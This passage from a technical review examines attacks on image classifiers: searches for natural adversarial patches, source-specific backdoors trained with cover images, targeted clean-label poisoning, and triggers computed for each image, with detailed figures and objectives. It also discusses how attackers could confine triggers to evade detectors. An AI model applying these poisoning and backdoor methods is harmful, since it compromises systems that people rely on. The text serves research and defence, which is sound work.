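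Casper and colleagues attribute the cats and children to biases in the training data, and the birds, lines and cars to the network's failure to separate things that look alike. This is plausible, since cats sit in cardboard boxes and children ride tricycles. But they infer these causes from the pictures and do not report counting how many training photos of cartons contain a cat.

They then tried largely unrelated source and target classes. They were concerned that a car's vision system might fail to notice a pedestrian, so they used ten kinds of clothing as source classes, including bikinis and trench coats, and ten traffic-related classes as targets, including fire engines and traffic lights.

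| Test | Class pairs | Natural patches | Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | Pairs in which a patch fooled the network on at least one photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar classes | 5,000 | 50,000 | 3,451 (6.9%) | 4,999 |
| Clothing to traffic | 100 | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 87 |

For 963 of the 5,000 similar pairs, the best patch reached a success rate of 50%. Casper and colleagues give this share as 19.5%, but 963 out of 5,000 is 19.3%.

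As a control for the similar pairs, they cut patches from the centre of photos of the target class and screened them in the same ratio, keeping one in thirty. Of these patches, 10.4% reached 50%. The natural triggers did worse, which is not surprising because the program had discarded anything that the network classified as the target. Getting two-thirds as many successes without using the target is a respectable result, but it would be more useful to know how well 300 randomly chosen photos would have done after the same screening, which this control does not show.

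Differences in setup may explain why the 10.4% is higher than the 2021 experiments would suggest, in which Casper and colleagues found that shrunken photos of the target had almost no effect. Those patches covered about 6% of the picture, compared with 15% for SNAFUE's. The 2021 experiments also used unscreened photos and random target classes, while SNAFUE uses classes that the network already confuses.

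In the clothing test, the synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the source photos, while the natural ones almost never did. The network clearly has weaknesses between these classes, so either ordinary photos rarely exploit them or SNAFUE fails to find the photos that do. Cosine similarity may be partly responsible, because it can find a photo that activates the right features but ignores how strongly it activates them. An optimised patch can probably activate them more strongly.

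### One photo or the whole class

The last column of the table supports a much weaker claim than the column before it. Each pair has ten patches and 50 source photos, which gives 500 chances for a label to change. If each had an independent 1% probability of success, at least one would succeed in 99.3% of pairs. Some photos are also so close to the boundary between two similar classes that almost any patch might change their label, perhaps just by covering part of the object.

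The same applies to individual patches. In the clothing test, 54% of the natural patches fooled the network on at least one photo. If every photo were equally easy to attack, an average success rate of about 1.5% per photo would produce that figure.

An attacker who can choose the photo may need the patch to work only once. But it must work on most photos of envelopes to show that cats make this network classify envelopes as cartons, because a single success may depend on something peculiar to that photo.

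Even the figures for the whole class are probably too high, because Casper and colleagues seem to have chosen and scored the patches on the same photos. SNAFUE chooses its ten patches by testing 300 candidates on all 50 of ImageNet's validation photos of the source class. Casper and colleagues then score the chosen patches on 50 source photos without describing a separate set. A patch that would fool the network on 40% of all possible source photos has about a one in ten chance of fooling it on at least 25 of a particular 50, and the screening favours patches that are lucky in this way. The problem is worse for the 963 best patches, which went through a further round of selection. Screening on 25 photos and scoring on the other 25 would have avoided it.

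As in 2021, Casper and colleagues do not report the off-source rate, so some of SNAFUE's finds could be universal triggers.

It is also unclear how much the synthetic patches contribute. In a test on 100 random pairs of classes, varying their number from 4 to 64 made little difference to the natural patches the program chose. Casper and colleagues think the synthetic patches largely duplicate one another. If so, the search could run much faster with fewer of them, but it may also miss weaknesses that a more varied set would reveal. Screening more natural photos did improve the results, though some improvement is almost inevitable when the same photos are used for both choosing and scoring.

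### Where the search fails

Casper and colleagues describe five ways SNAFUE can fail, but don't say how common each is. The simplest is that the pool may not contain the feature that would fool the network. *GH-ESD* (2025), a tool for finding groups of images on which a vision model does badly, has the same limitation, because it cannot statistically detect a failure that the evaluation data barely cover. SNAFUE can also miss a feature that is in the pool.

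The program sometimes returns objects that merely resemble the target. In a search for patches that make the network classify hippopotamuses as Indian elephants, it returned African elephants. The filter should remove such photos, but it relies on the attacked network's own classifications. It can also wrongly discard an unrelated object that the network rates as a likely example of the target even on its own, although the user might want to know about exactly this sort of association.

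In other cases the patches work, but it is unclear why. The photos that made the classifier mistake damselflies for dragonflies had little in common. Among those that made it mistake redbones for vizslas (both dog breeds), several showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and looking at the photos does not reveal which of these shared features matters.

### Replacing the person who reads the photos

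Casper and colleagues also tried to automate the final interpretation. For five sets of ten patches, they used the image-captioning model BLIP to describe each photo, then asked ChatGPT (version 3.5) to summarise what the captions had in common.

The summaries for the cats and the children were right. Those for the black and white birds and the red and orange cars mentioned birds and vehicles but not their colours. For the parallel lines, ChatGPT found no common theme. Captions tend to name objects, so the method worked when the important feature was an object and failed when it was a colour or pattern. Casper and colleagues concluded that people were clearly better than this combination of models. Both models are now old, and five examples are too few to say much about automated captioning in general.

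A summary of the chosen photos also lacks a point of comparison. If half the photos show grass, that means little unless grass is rarer in the rest of the pool. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for models that rank images by how well they match a text query. BLIP captions every image, and a language model, Llama 3.1, extracts objects and qualities from the captions. The program then compares how often each one appears in the top-ranked images and in the whole collection. On a set of face photos, for instance, the query "good" returned a disproportionate number of smiling faces.

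The captions contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues show that these need not reverse the result. Let α be the probability that the captioner mentions a feature when it is present, and β the probability that it does so when the feature is absent. Then, on average,

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

Suppose 50% of the top-ranked faces and 30% of all faces are smiling, and that captions mention a smile for 60% of smiling faces (α = 0.6) and 10% of the others (β = 0.1). The captions will then mention smiles in 35% of the top-ranked images and 25% of all images. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 10 but keeps its direction. This calculation assumes that the captioner makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups. If it detects smiles more reliably in the kind of photo that the model ranks highly, the captions can show a difference where none exists.

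As a check, Parent and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second collection of faces, and 14 of the 15 associations they could compare had the same direction. SNAFUE could similarly compare captions of its chosen patches with those of the whole pool, though ten patches are too few to reveal anything but a very strong pattern.

Another option is to test the description itself. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, an agent built around a language model that can interpret images. SAIA proposes a feature that a vision model may rely on, then generates and edits images to test the idea. After it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for new images with and without the feature. If the vision model's scores for the two groups do not differ enough, SAIA revises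 its conclusion and tries again, for up to ten rounds. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 artificial models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds that are not on a beach. Its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of agents that did not check their conclusions. The agent also examined widely used models and found that CLIP, which matches images with text, relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

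A smaller test is closer to the problem of source-conditioned triggers because it involved combinations of features. In five models, the score was high only if two features were both present, such as a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA identified both features in four of these models. In another five models, either feature was enough for a high score, and SAIA found both in only one, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Although the groups were small, the result suggests that an agent that stops at the first satisfactory explanation can miss a second trigger.

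SAIA can also test only what its image generator can draw, and its language model has built-in biases about what is likely. SAIA did worse on models with deliberately unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when men wear the apron.

### Later searches for natural failures

SNAFUE's successors mostly start from a single class or query instead of a source and a target. The closest to it is Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, who look for images in which a vision-language model, one that answers questions about pictures, claims to see an object that is not there. They optimise a generated image to minimise

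−log P("yes") − log(1 − D)

P("yes") is the probability that the model answers yes to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?", and D is a separate detector's confidence that the image contains a leopard. The result should fool the model without showing the object. The program then retrieves real images that resemble the synthetic ones, as SNAFUE does. But it searches ReLAION-5B, a web-scale image collection, so gaps in the pool are less of a problem.

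For each object, the program makes 50 such images and retrieves 20 real images for each. It keeps the retrieved images that fool the model and in which the detector does not find the object. Then it retrieves up to 50 neighbours of each image it has kept, removes near-duplicates, and checks whether the rest fool the model too. This guards against a weakness of SNAFUE, since a photo that fools the model by chance is unlikely to have many neighbours that also fool it. Across three models and 380 objects, Augustin and colleagues found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. They checked 3,800 of the images found for one model by hand and found that 5.2% contained the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous.

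They also ran a comparison that is missing from the work on SNAFUE. A language model wrote 50 text prompts for each object, and the program searched for real images using either these prompts or optimised images that started from them. For the model PaliGemma, the prompts led to 1,892 clusters and the optimised images to 3,895. The optimised images also led to stranger failures. When the object was a dam, the prompts mostly led to waterfalls and stretches of water, while the optimised images also led to cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet. This is good evidence that optimising against the model finds associations that neither a person nor a language model would guess.

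Many of the images also fool other models. When Augustin and colleagues showed them to other vision-language models, the average share that fooled those models ranged from 11% to 60%. But the program retrieves whole scenes, so it does not show which part of a scene causes the failure, or whether that part would still fool a model when pasted into a photo of something else.

Other tools sort existing images into groups. *HiBug2* (2025) labels images with attributes and looks for combinations on which a model performs badly. It found about 500 such groups for CLIP. It also predicted groups it had not seen, and the performance of the classifiers in its experiments fell by up to 64.6% on these. A combination of attributes can capture a failure that depends on the source class, such as poor performance on one kind of object against one kind of background. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language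 Models using RL* (2026) instead trains one model to generate questions that another answers incorrectly. This search varies the question but not the image, so it can expose a weak skill, such as counting, without identifying a visual trigger.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, train a second network to break a vision transformer's activations into concepts, and use its weights to estimate how strongly each concept influences another. A concept is suspicious if it strongly influences the one that represents a class but is rarely active alongside it in photos of that class. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, this method picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier researchers had found. They report only these two classes for this search, and a person still has to name each concept by looking at the images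 that activate it most strongly. Pasting a bird feeder into photos of other birds would directly test whether it works as a trigger.

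## Planting a trigger that works on only one class

An attacker who poisons only stop signs would probably create a trigger that also works on many other signs. When Tang and colleagues poisoned 200 traffic signs from one class, the network classified 54.6% of triggered images from all 43 classes as the target class, although none of the training images from the other 42 classes had the trigger. That figure includes the source and target classes. Excluding them, the rate would still be about 52% if all classes were equally common.

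### What the network learns from one class

Tang and colleagues repeated the attack with more source classes, taking 200 images from each. With ten source classes, the share of triggered images assigned to the target rose to 95.8%. This attack also used ten times as many poisoned images, so they ran a second series with the same total numbers of images, all taken from a single class. The table gives the share of triggered images assigned to the target, pooled across all classes.

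| Poisoned images | All from one class | Spread over several classes |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (1.0% of the data) | 56.7% | 69.6% (two classes) |
| 600 (1.5%) | 59.9% | 74.9% (three classes) |
| 1,000 (2.5%) | 63.2% | 83.1% (five classes) |
| 2,000 (4.9%) | 67.1% | 95.8% (ten classes) |

The variety of source classes mattered more than the number of images. Going from 200 to 2,000 images of one class added 12.5 percentage points, and spreading the 2,000 over ten classes added another 28.7. Very little of the second gain comes from counting ten source classes instead of one. If all classes were equally common, the rate for the 32 classes that were neither source nor target would be about 95%.

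They also pasted the trigger onto random images from outside the 43 classes. Even the network trained on 200 poisoned images from one class assigned 98.7% of these random images to the target. The trigger therefore works without the source class's features. *DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors with limited data, describes the trigger as a strong feature of the target label, much like the other features the network uses to recognise that class. Tang and colleagues describe it as a shortcut that bypasses the rest of the image.

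The shortcut succeeds on nearly all the random images but on only about half of the real signs from other classes, probably because a real sign provides evidence for its own class that the trigger has to outweigh. Poisoning one class only trains the network to make the trigger strong enough to outweigh the evidence for that class. Each further source class adds another kind of evidence to outweigh, so the trigger also becomes more effective on signs that the attacker never poisoned.

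These results matter for how researchers define their attacks. *BadPatches* (2025), a paper on attacking vision networks made up of specialised sub-networks, calls an attack source-specific if the attacker draws the poisoned images from one chosen class. By that definition, the attack that sent 54.6% of all triggered signs to the target was source-specific.

### Cover images

In these experiments, every triggered image in the training set has the target label. The poisoned data therefore fit the broad rule "a trigger means the target class" as well as the narrower rule "a trigger on a source-class image means the target class".

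Tang and colleagues supplied the contradiction with cover images, the correctly labelled triggered images from other classes. They call the result a targeted contamination attack, or TaCT. The training set now contains three kinds of image:

| Image | Trigger | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Any class, clean | No | Correct |
| Source class, poisoned | Yes | Target class |
| Some other classes, cover | Yes | Correct |

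A network that follows the broader rule gets the cover images wrong. To get both kinds of triggered image right, it has to use the trigger and the rest of the image together. Other papers call the result a "partial" backdoor, and *DeBackdoor* calls it a "One2One" attack.

The attack needs very few cover images. With 2% attack images (roughly 800) and 0.1% cover images (roughly 40), the network assigned 97.0% of triggered source images to the target and misclassified only 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. Without cover images, a network trained with a similar number of attack images from one class had assigned around 60% of all triggered images to the target.

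Some 40 images out of about 40,000 can have such an effect because the training loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 99% on every ordinary image. Each image then adds about 0.01 to the loss, or 400 in total. If the network also follows the broader rule and gives the correct labels of the 40 cover images a probability of 1%, each of those adds 4.6, or 184 in total. A thousandth of the data would then account for nearly a third of the loss, so training would push the network strongly to change the rule.

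Adding more cover images lowered the off-source rate to 8.5% with 0.2% cover images and 4.8% with 0.6%. The rate then stayed level, at 4.7% with 1%. The success rate varied between 96.3% and 98.0% across the whole series without any clear trend, and was 98.0% with 1% cover images. In this range, the attacker could confine the trigger more tightly while barely reducing the success rate.

The remaining 4.7% may not be due to the trigger. Tang and colleagues describe the figure as the share of triggered images from other classes that the network misclassifies, but they don't say whether this includes wrong labels other than the target. If it does, most of these mistakes are probably ordinary ones, since the same network misclassified 3.5% of clean images.

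The attacker does not seem to need cover images from every class. When Tang and colleagues tested detectors on the traffic signs, they took the cover images from only two classes. They do not report separate rates for those two and for the 40 classes that the network never saw with a trigger, so it is unclear whether the trigger was weaker on the two cover classes.

They also ran TaCT on larger networks and other data, with 2% attack images and 1% cover images. They used ResNet50 for ImageNet, ResNet101 for a large collection of faces called MegaFace, and a small network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photos in ten classes. Three of their four triggers succeeded on 93% to 99% of source images on every dataset, and the fourth succeeded on 81% to 85%. Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of that of the networks without a backdoor on ImageNet and MegaFace, but fell by as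 much as 3.7 points on CIFAR-10. They do not report off-source rates for these networks, so the results do not show how well the cover images confined the triggers to the source class.

### What happens to the representations

Cover images also change how the network represents a triggered image. Tang and colleagues plotted the representations along the two directions in which they varied most.

They began with an ordinary poisoning attack that used two source classes. In a network without the backdoor, triggered signs from the two classes formed separate clusters. In the backdoored network, these clusters largely merged but stayed apart from the genuine signs of the target class. The trigger had hidden most of the difference between the two source classes, as one would expect if the network used it as a shortcut.

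With cover images, the separation disappeared from the plot, and triggered source signs mingled with genuine signs of the target class.

A small example suggests why this might happen. Suppose a clean image scores 10 for its own class and 0 for every other class. A universal trigger has to make the network label any sign "speed limit", which it can do by adding 15 to that class's score. A triggered stop sign then scores 10 for "stop" and 15 for "speed limit", which is unlike any genuine sign. A source-specific trigger could instead subtract 9 from the "stop" score and add 9 to the "speed limit" score. A triggered stop sign would then score 1 for "stop" and 9 for "speed limit", close to the 0 and 10 of a genuine speed-limit sign. A triggered warning sign would still score 10 for "warning" but also 9 for "speed limit", so the network would label it correctly by only one point.

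Real networks may not work this way, and nobody has shown that TaCT does, but the example fits both main observations. A trigger that mainly replaces evidence for the source class with evidence for the target has little effect on the labels of other classes, and it makes triggered source images look like genuine members of the target class. The narrow margin on warning signs would also explain why some images from other classes are still classified as the target.

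The survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) notes that a partial backdoor has to act on both the trigger and the existing features of the source class. How thoroughly the two mix seems to depend on the trigger's size and position. Tang and colleagues found that small triggers in the centre of the image produced the most mingled representations.

Representations that mingle in two dimensions can still differ, because the vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. SCAn, the detector Tang and colleagues propose in the same paper, can separate the two groups using statistics from all the classes.

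### A second measurement

*CASSOCK* presents attacks designed to evade detectors, but it also gives independent results for an ordinary source-specific attack with cover images, which it uses as a baseline. The researchers chose one source class and one target class, put a small square in the corner of 5% of the source images and 5% of the images from other classes, and averaged the results over six runs with different classes.

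| Attack | Data | Success rate | Off-source rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, 0.1% cover images | German traffic signs | 97.0% | 12.1% |
| Tang and colleagues, 1% cover images | German traffic signs | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| *CASSOCK* baseline | MNIST digits | 97.2% | 5.6% |
| *CASSOCK* baseline | CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 13.7% |
| *CASSOCK* baseline | German traffic signs | 93.4% | 15.1% |
| *CASSOCK* baseline | Faces | 48.7% | 0% |

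On the traffic signs, the baseline did worse than TaCT on both measures. This may be because *CASSOCK* used a different network and poisoned 5% of one class, which is far fewer images than 2% of the whole dataset. Its researchers also had little incentive to tune a baseline they hoped to beat. Still, their results suggest that an attacker who follows the basic recipe can't count on an off-source rate below 5%.

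*CASSOCK* also found a trade-off between a high success rate and a low off-source rate. On CIFAR-10, both rates rose when the share of poisoned source images increased from 10% to 60% and the share of cover images stayed at 10%. Both fell when the share of cover images increased instead. Extra cover images teach the network to respond less to the trigger in general, including on the source class. Tang and colleagues may have missed this effect because, in their series, attack images always outnumbered cover images by at least two to one.

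The trade-off was severe in the test on faces. The source class was one man, George Robertson, the target was Colin Powell, and the trigger was a pair of sunglasses. With the off-source rate held at 0%, fewer than half of the triggered photos of Robertson fooled the network. The researchers suggest that face recognition is a harder task. The attack may also have had too few images to learn from, since the dataset contains 13,233 photos of 5,749 people, or about 2.3 per person. The researchers also retrained only the last four layers of an existing network.

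Adding source classes raised both the success rate and the off-source rate, as Tang and colleagues also found without cover images. Planting several source-specific backdoors in one network made every measure worse, including clean accuracy.

### Larger and newer networks

A larger network might learn the narrower rule more easily. When *CASSOCK* replaced its eight-layer network with ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the baseline attack's success rate rose slightly and its off-source rate fell.

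The attack still works in recent tests. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, used TaCT as one of twelve attacks for testing a new detector on ResNet-18. They succeeded in planting it with the following amounts of poisoned data:

| Data | Classes | Attack images | Cover images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2% (1,000) | 3% (1,500) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.5% (250) | 0.75% (375) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.2% (200) | 0.3% (300) |

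In each case the attack success rate was above 80%, the minimum Yang and colleagues set for including an attack. Three other attacks did not reach 80% on the two datasets with more classes. The percentages make the attack seem to need less poisoned data as the number of classes grows, partly because they are shares of the whole training set. A class in CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet has 500 training images, so 200 attack images is 40% of the size of a class. For CIFAR-10 the figure is 20%. Yang and colleagues measured clean accuracy and attack success, which do not show whether the trigger also worked on images from other classes.

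*T-Backdoor* (2026) attacks spiking neural networks, which process brief pulses instead of ordinary pixel values, using triggers that change the timing of the pulses. Its source-specific attack worked poorly. With three source classes, the success rate was 79% to 84%, but 27% to 41% of triggered images from other classes also activated the backdoor. Clean accuracy was only 50% to 54% on the source classes, compared with 67% to 68% overall, though the source classes may be harder to classify. The paper concludes that source-specific attacks on these networks need a better training method.

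Source-specific results for vision transformers are hard to find. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the common backdoor setup using only a trigger and a target class. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) planted an ordinary BadNets trigger in three sizes of transformer by retraining networks already trained on clean data. Poisoning 1% of the images was not enough for the two smaller transformers, so the researchers raised the share to 10%. If small transformers are slow to learn even this simple rule, they may need still more poisoned data to learn one that also depends on the source class. A larger transformer could learn it more easily, as ResNet50 did, but confirming either would take a direct test.

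### What the attacker gains and pays

A source-specific trigger is less likely to go off by accident. *CASSOCK* gives the example of a face-recognition system whose trigger is a pair of glasses. If the trigger is universal, the system may misidentify ordinary users who wear similar glasses. They would probably complain, and the operator might then discover the backdoor. If the trigger works on only one person, most of these users will notice nothing.

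This benefit is much smaller when the trigger is unusual. Many people wear sunglasses, but hardly anyone sticks a picture of a bomb on a stop sign. Cover images also don't eliminate accidents. If equal numbers of signs from all 43 classes happened to carry the trigger, *CASSOCK*'s baseline rates imply that about 87% of the signs wrongly assigned to the target would come from outside the source class, because 41 of the classes are neither the source nor the target. The rates in these experiments are also for exact copies of the trigger, whereas accidents would usually involve objects that only look similar, which might activate the backdoor less often.

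The attacker also gains some protection from the many detectors that look for universal triggers.

The main drawback for the attacker is needing influence over data from other classes. An attacker planting a universal trigger can use images from any available class, but TaCT requires triggered images from the source class and at least a few others.

Often this is a minor obstacle. When a user outsources the training, one of the routes Gao and colleagues describe, the dishonest trainer already has all the data. An attacker who contributes to a public collection of traffic signs can photograph other signs with the same sticker and submit them with their correct labels. A reviewer checking the labels would have no reason to reject these photos, but might wonder why so many signs have the same sticker. The poisoned source images are riskier to submit because their labels are plainly wrong.

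Planting such a trigger is harder when different people control different classes. *STRIP* (2019), which introduces a method for detecting triggered images, makes this point about federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A participant who has images of only some classes cannot alter images of the others. An attacker could face the same obstacle in a face-recognition system if each employee supplied their own photos. The crooked administrator could submit pictures of himself wearing the trigger, but he would also need pictures of colleagues wearing it, submitted under their own names.

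Later changes to the model may also weaken the backdoor. *CASSOCK* reports that the baseline's success rate fell to 61% after retraining the last four layers of a backdoored CIFAR-10 network on clean images for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The paper did not run the same test on a universal trigger, so it is unclear whether tying the trigger to one class made the backdoor more fragile.

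## Attacks aimed at single images and triggers that change with the image

Cover images restrict a trigger to one class. An attacker can aim more narrowly by poisoning the training data so that the network mislabels one chosen image without a trigger. Alternatively, the attacker can use a program to compute a different trigger for each image, so that a trigger copied from one image fails on another.

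### Poisoning aimed at one image

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, considered attackers who cannot alter the image they want misclassified, perhaps because a guard watches people as they face the camera. These attackers can only add images to the training data, and someone else labels those images honestly, so each one has to look like the class it is labeled as. Papers on this kind of attack call the image to be misclassified the "target" and use "base class" or "poison class" for what papers on triggers call the target class.

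To make a poisoned image, the attacker takes an ordinary picture b of the target class and searches for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β·‖x − b‖²

Here t is the chosen image and f gives the network's representation of an image. The left term is small when the network represents x much as it represents t. The right term is small when x has nearly the same pixels as b, so that people still see a picture of the target class. The number β sets the balance between the two terms. If β were zero, x could be a copy of t, and if it were enormous, x would stay identical to b. With a suitable value, a person labels x "frog", but the network represents it almost exactly like one particular aeroplane.

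If the victim retrains only the last layer of an existing network, the representations stay fixed, so the layer has to learn to classify this point as a frog. It then usually classifies the aeroplane next to it as a frog too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, retraining its last layer to tell dogs from fish on 1,800 photos plus one poisoned image. They repeated the attack for each of 1,099 test photos, with a new poisoned image and a newly trained layer for each, and every attack succeeded. An earlier method had a 57% success rate on the same task. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

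The researchers acknowledge that their setup helped the attack. The layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so its weights could always be set to give the poison its label. With more data, fitting the other images might have meant misclassifying the poison.

Retraining every layer makes the attack much harder. In a small network for CIFAR-10, a single poison failed because training adjusted the early layers until the network represented the poison like any other frog, while still representing the chosen aeroplane like other aeroplanes. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisons, each blended with a faint copy of the chosen image. The network classified the chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials (margin of error roughly ±18 points). Even in these trials, the network started from trained weights.

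### Networks trained from scratch

*MetaPoison* (2020) was the first attack to succeed with correctly labelled poisons against networks trained from random weights. It simulates steps of the victim's training to find out how each change to a poison would affect the result. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that this takes as much computation as nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training, and proposed gradient matching, which takes less.

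An attacker who could add the chosen image itself, with the wrong label, would have an easy job, because ordinary training would teach the network that label. Each training step moves the weights in a direction that reduces the loss. Geiping and colleagues make small changes to correctly labelled images until these images push the weights in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled image would. They measure the mismatch as

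1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. The mismatch is 0 if the directions are the same and 1 if they are at right angles. The victim then learns a wrong label for an image that is not in the training set.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if θ stays safely below 90 degrees and the training steps are small enough, the loss for the wrong label keeps falling until it levels off. The loss may level off before the label changes. The attacker also optimises θ for only one set of weights, and the match may not last as the weights change. In a poisoned ResNet-18, the two directions stayed positively aligned on average throughout training.

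One comparison covered four methods on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned. The "bullseye polytope" method is related to feature collision and surrounds the chosen image's representation with those of poisoned images.

| Method | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 78.8% | 3.8% |
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.3% |
| *MetaPoison* | 35.0% | 42.5% |

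Feature collision almost completely fails on the deeper network. Geiping and colleagues had an interest in that result, since they rebuilt the older attack inside their own system. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reported a similar result on a separate benchmark in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, although that paper shares an author, Tom Goldstein, with *Witches' Brew*. Feature collision succeeded in 0% to 3% of 100 cases, depending on the network. They also found that poisoning attacks are highly sensitive to the test setup.

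Gradient matching did much better on the benchmark, but not as well as in the table. Its success rate was 45% on ResNet-18, for which Geiping and colleagues had made the poisons, and only 8% on VGG11, a different kind of network. Making the poisons with a mixture of networks raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. In the benchmark, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, half the limit in the ResNet-18 test above.

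The method also works on ImageNet. Poisoning 0.05% of the training images, or about 640, made a ResNet-18 trained from scratch mislabel the chosen image in eight of ten cases, with one training run per case. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data for one case to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier without revealing its design. In five training runs, the attacker's label was the top prediction once and among the top five every time.

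### What a success rate counts

These percentages count the networks that misclassified a single target image, whereas those for source-specific triggers count the images that one network misclassified. In Tang and colleagues' attack on traffic signs, for example, a single network misclassified 97% of the triggered source images. The 90% for gradient matching means that 72 out of 80 networks each misclassified one image. Geiping and colleagues picked ten random cases, made a poisoned dataset for each, and trained eight networks on each dataset. The 1,099 successes with dogs and fish likewise took 1,099 separate attacks.

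Making a network mislabel one image shows much less than making it mislabel a whole class. The network only has to go wrong at one point, and it may still label another photo of the same object correctly. Geiping and colleagues give the example of a piece of luggage that an attacker wants a security system to classify as safe. This limitation matters there because a scanner is unlikely to produce exactly the same picture twice. The advantage for the attacker is that nobody has to alter the image when the system is in use.

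Both groups count an attack as successful only if the chosen image gets the label the attacker wanted. Any other wrong label counts as a failure.

Averages over chosen images also hide large differences in success between attacks. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 aeroplanes, trying all nine wrong labels for each and training eight networks per attack. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the attacks worked on all eight networks and 17.4% worked less than 40% of the time.

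Xu and colleagues could partly predict which images would be harder to attack. They trained networks on clean data and recorded how often each image was labelled correctly throughout training. The attack's success rate was 47% for the 50 aeroplanes that the networks recognised most consistently and 94% for the 50 they recognised least consistently. Shafahi and colleagues had seen a similar but smaller difference, with 70% success on unusual aeroplanes and 53% on random ones. The prediction was unreliable on Tiny ImageNet, which Xu and colleagues attribute to networks that had not learned the task well enough.

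Some of the easy successes may be mistakes the network would have made without the attack. In one analysis, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and label because a clean network already gave the image the label the attacker wanted. Such mistakes can't explain every success, however. Clean networks almost never recognised one car, but in 71 of 72 networks the attack gave it the label the attacker had chosen from the nine wrong ones.

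Xu and colleagues recommend reporting results on the hardest images. This is a sensible test of the attack when the attacker needs one particular image misclassified. An attacker who can pick any image will pick an easy one, so a defender should worry about the easy images.

### Triggers computed for each image

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, replaced the fixed trigger pattern with one that a small network, the generator, computes from each image. The attacker controls all of training and trains the generator together with the classifier.

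Nguyen and Tran compute a different trigger for each image and require that it work only on that image. Any other image stamped with it should keep its correct label. To test this, they stamp each test image with the trigger of another image chosen at random and measure how often the classifier still labels it correctly.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* hides a string in each image as noise. It assumes a weaker attacker, who can change some training images and their labels but does not control the training. Under the paper's definition, triggers must differ between images, but one image's trigger may still work on another. The researchers measured whether it does.

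| Attack | Data | Network | Success with the image's own trigger | Result with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran | MNIST | Small convolutional network | 99.5% | 95.3% labelled correctly |
| Nguyen and Tran | CIFAR-10 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 99.3% | 88.2% labelled correctly |
| Nguyen and Tran | German traffic signs | PreAct ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 96.8% labelled correctly |
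| *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* | ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-18 | 99.5% | 23.3% assigned to the target |
| *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* | Faces of 100 people | ResNet-18 | 100% | 98.1% assigned to the target |

The last column mixes two opposite measures because the papers don't all report the same one. On CIFAR-10, 11.8% of the images with a mismatched trigger got a wrong label, compared with 5.4% of clean images. So the mismatched triggers caused some errors, but Nguyen and Tran do not report how many of the wrong labels were the target class.

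The classifier has to learn during training to ignore mismatched triggers. Nguyen and Tran included training images that carried another image's trigger but kept the correct label, which serve the same purpose as cover images in a source-specific attack. When they left these out, the attack still worked, but the classifier correctly labeled only about 10% of images with a mismatched trigger. With ten classes, one would expect this result if it assigned nearly every image to the target class. The generator had produced varied patterns that all worked as universal triggers, and Neural Cleanse easily detected the backdoor.

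The face results are a natural example of this. Each face carries different noise, but noise made for one face works on almost any other. A defender who copied the noise to another face would therefore see the label change, which normally shouldn't happen with a sample-specific trigger. The researchers suggest that the network learned a more general trigger because faces look so alike.

*UMD* (2023), a paper on detecting backdoors in finished models, points out that the same process makes the trigger for every image, even when the triggers are not interchangeable. It describes accurate recovery of that process as an open problem. Both attacks are narrow only in that each pattern belongs to one image, since they aim to send images of every class to the target. The noise attack even worked on nearly 100% of images made of random pixels.

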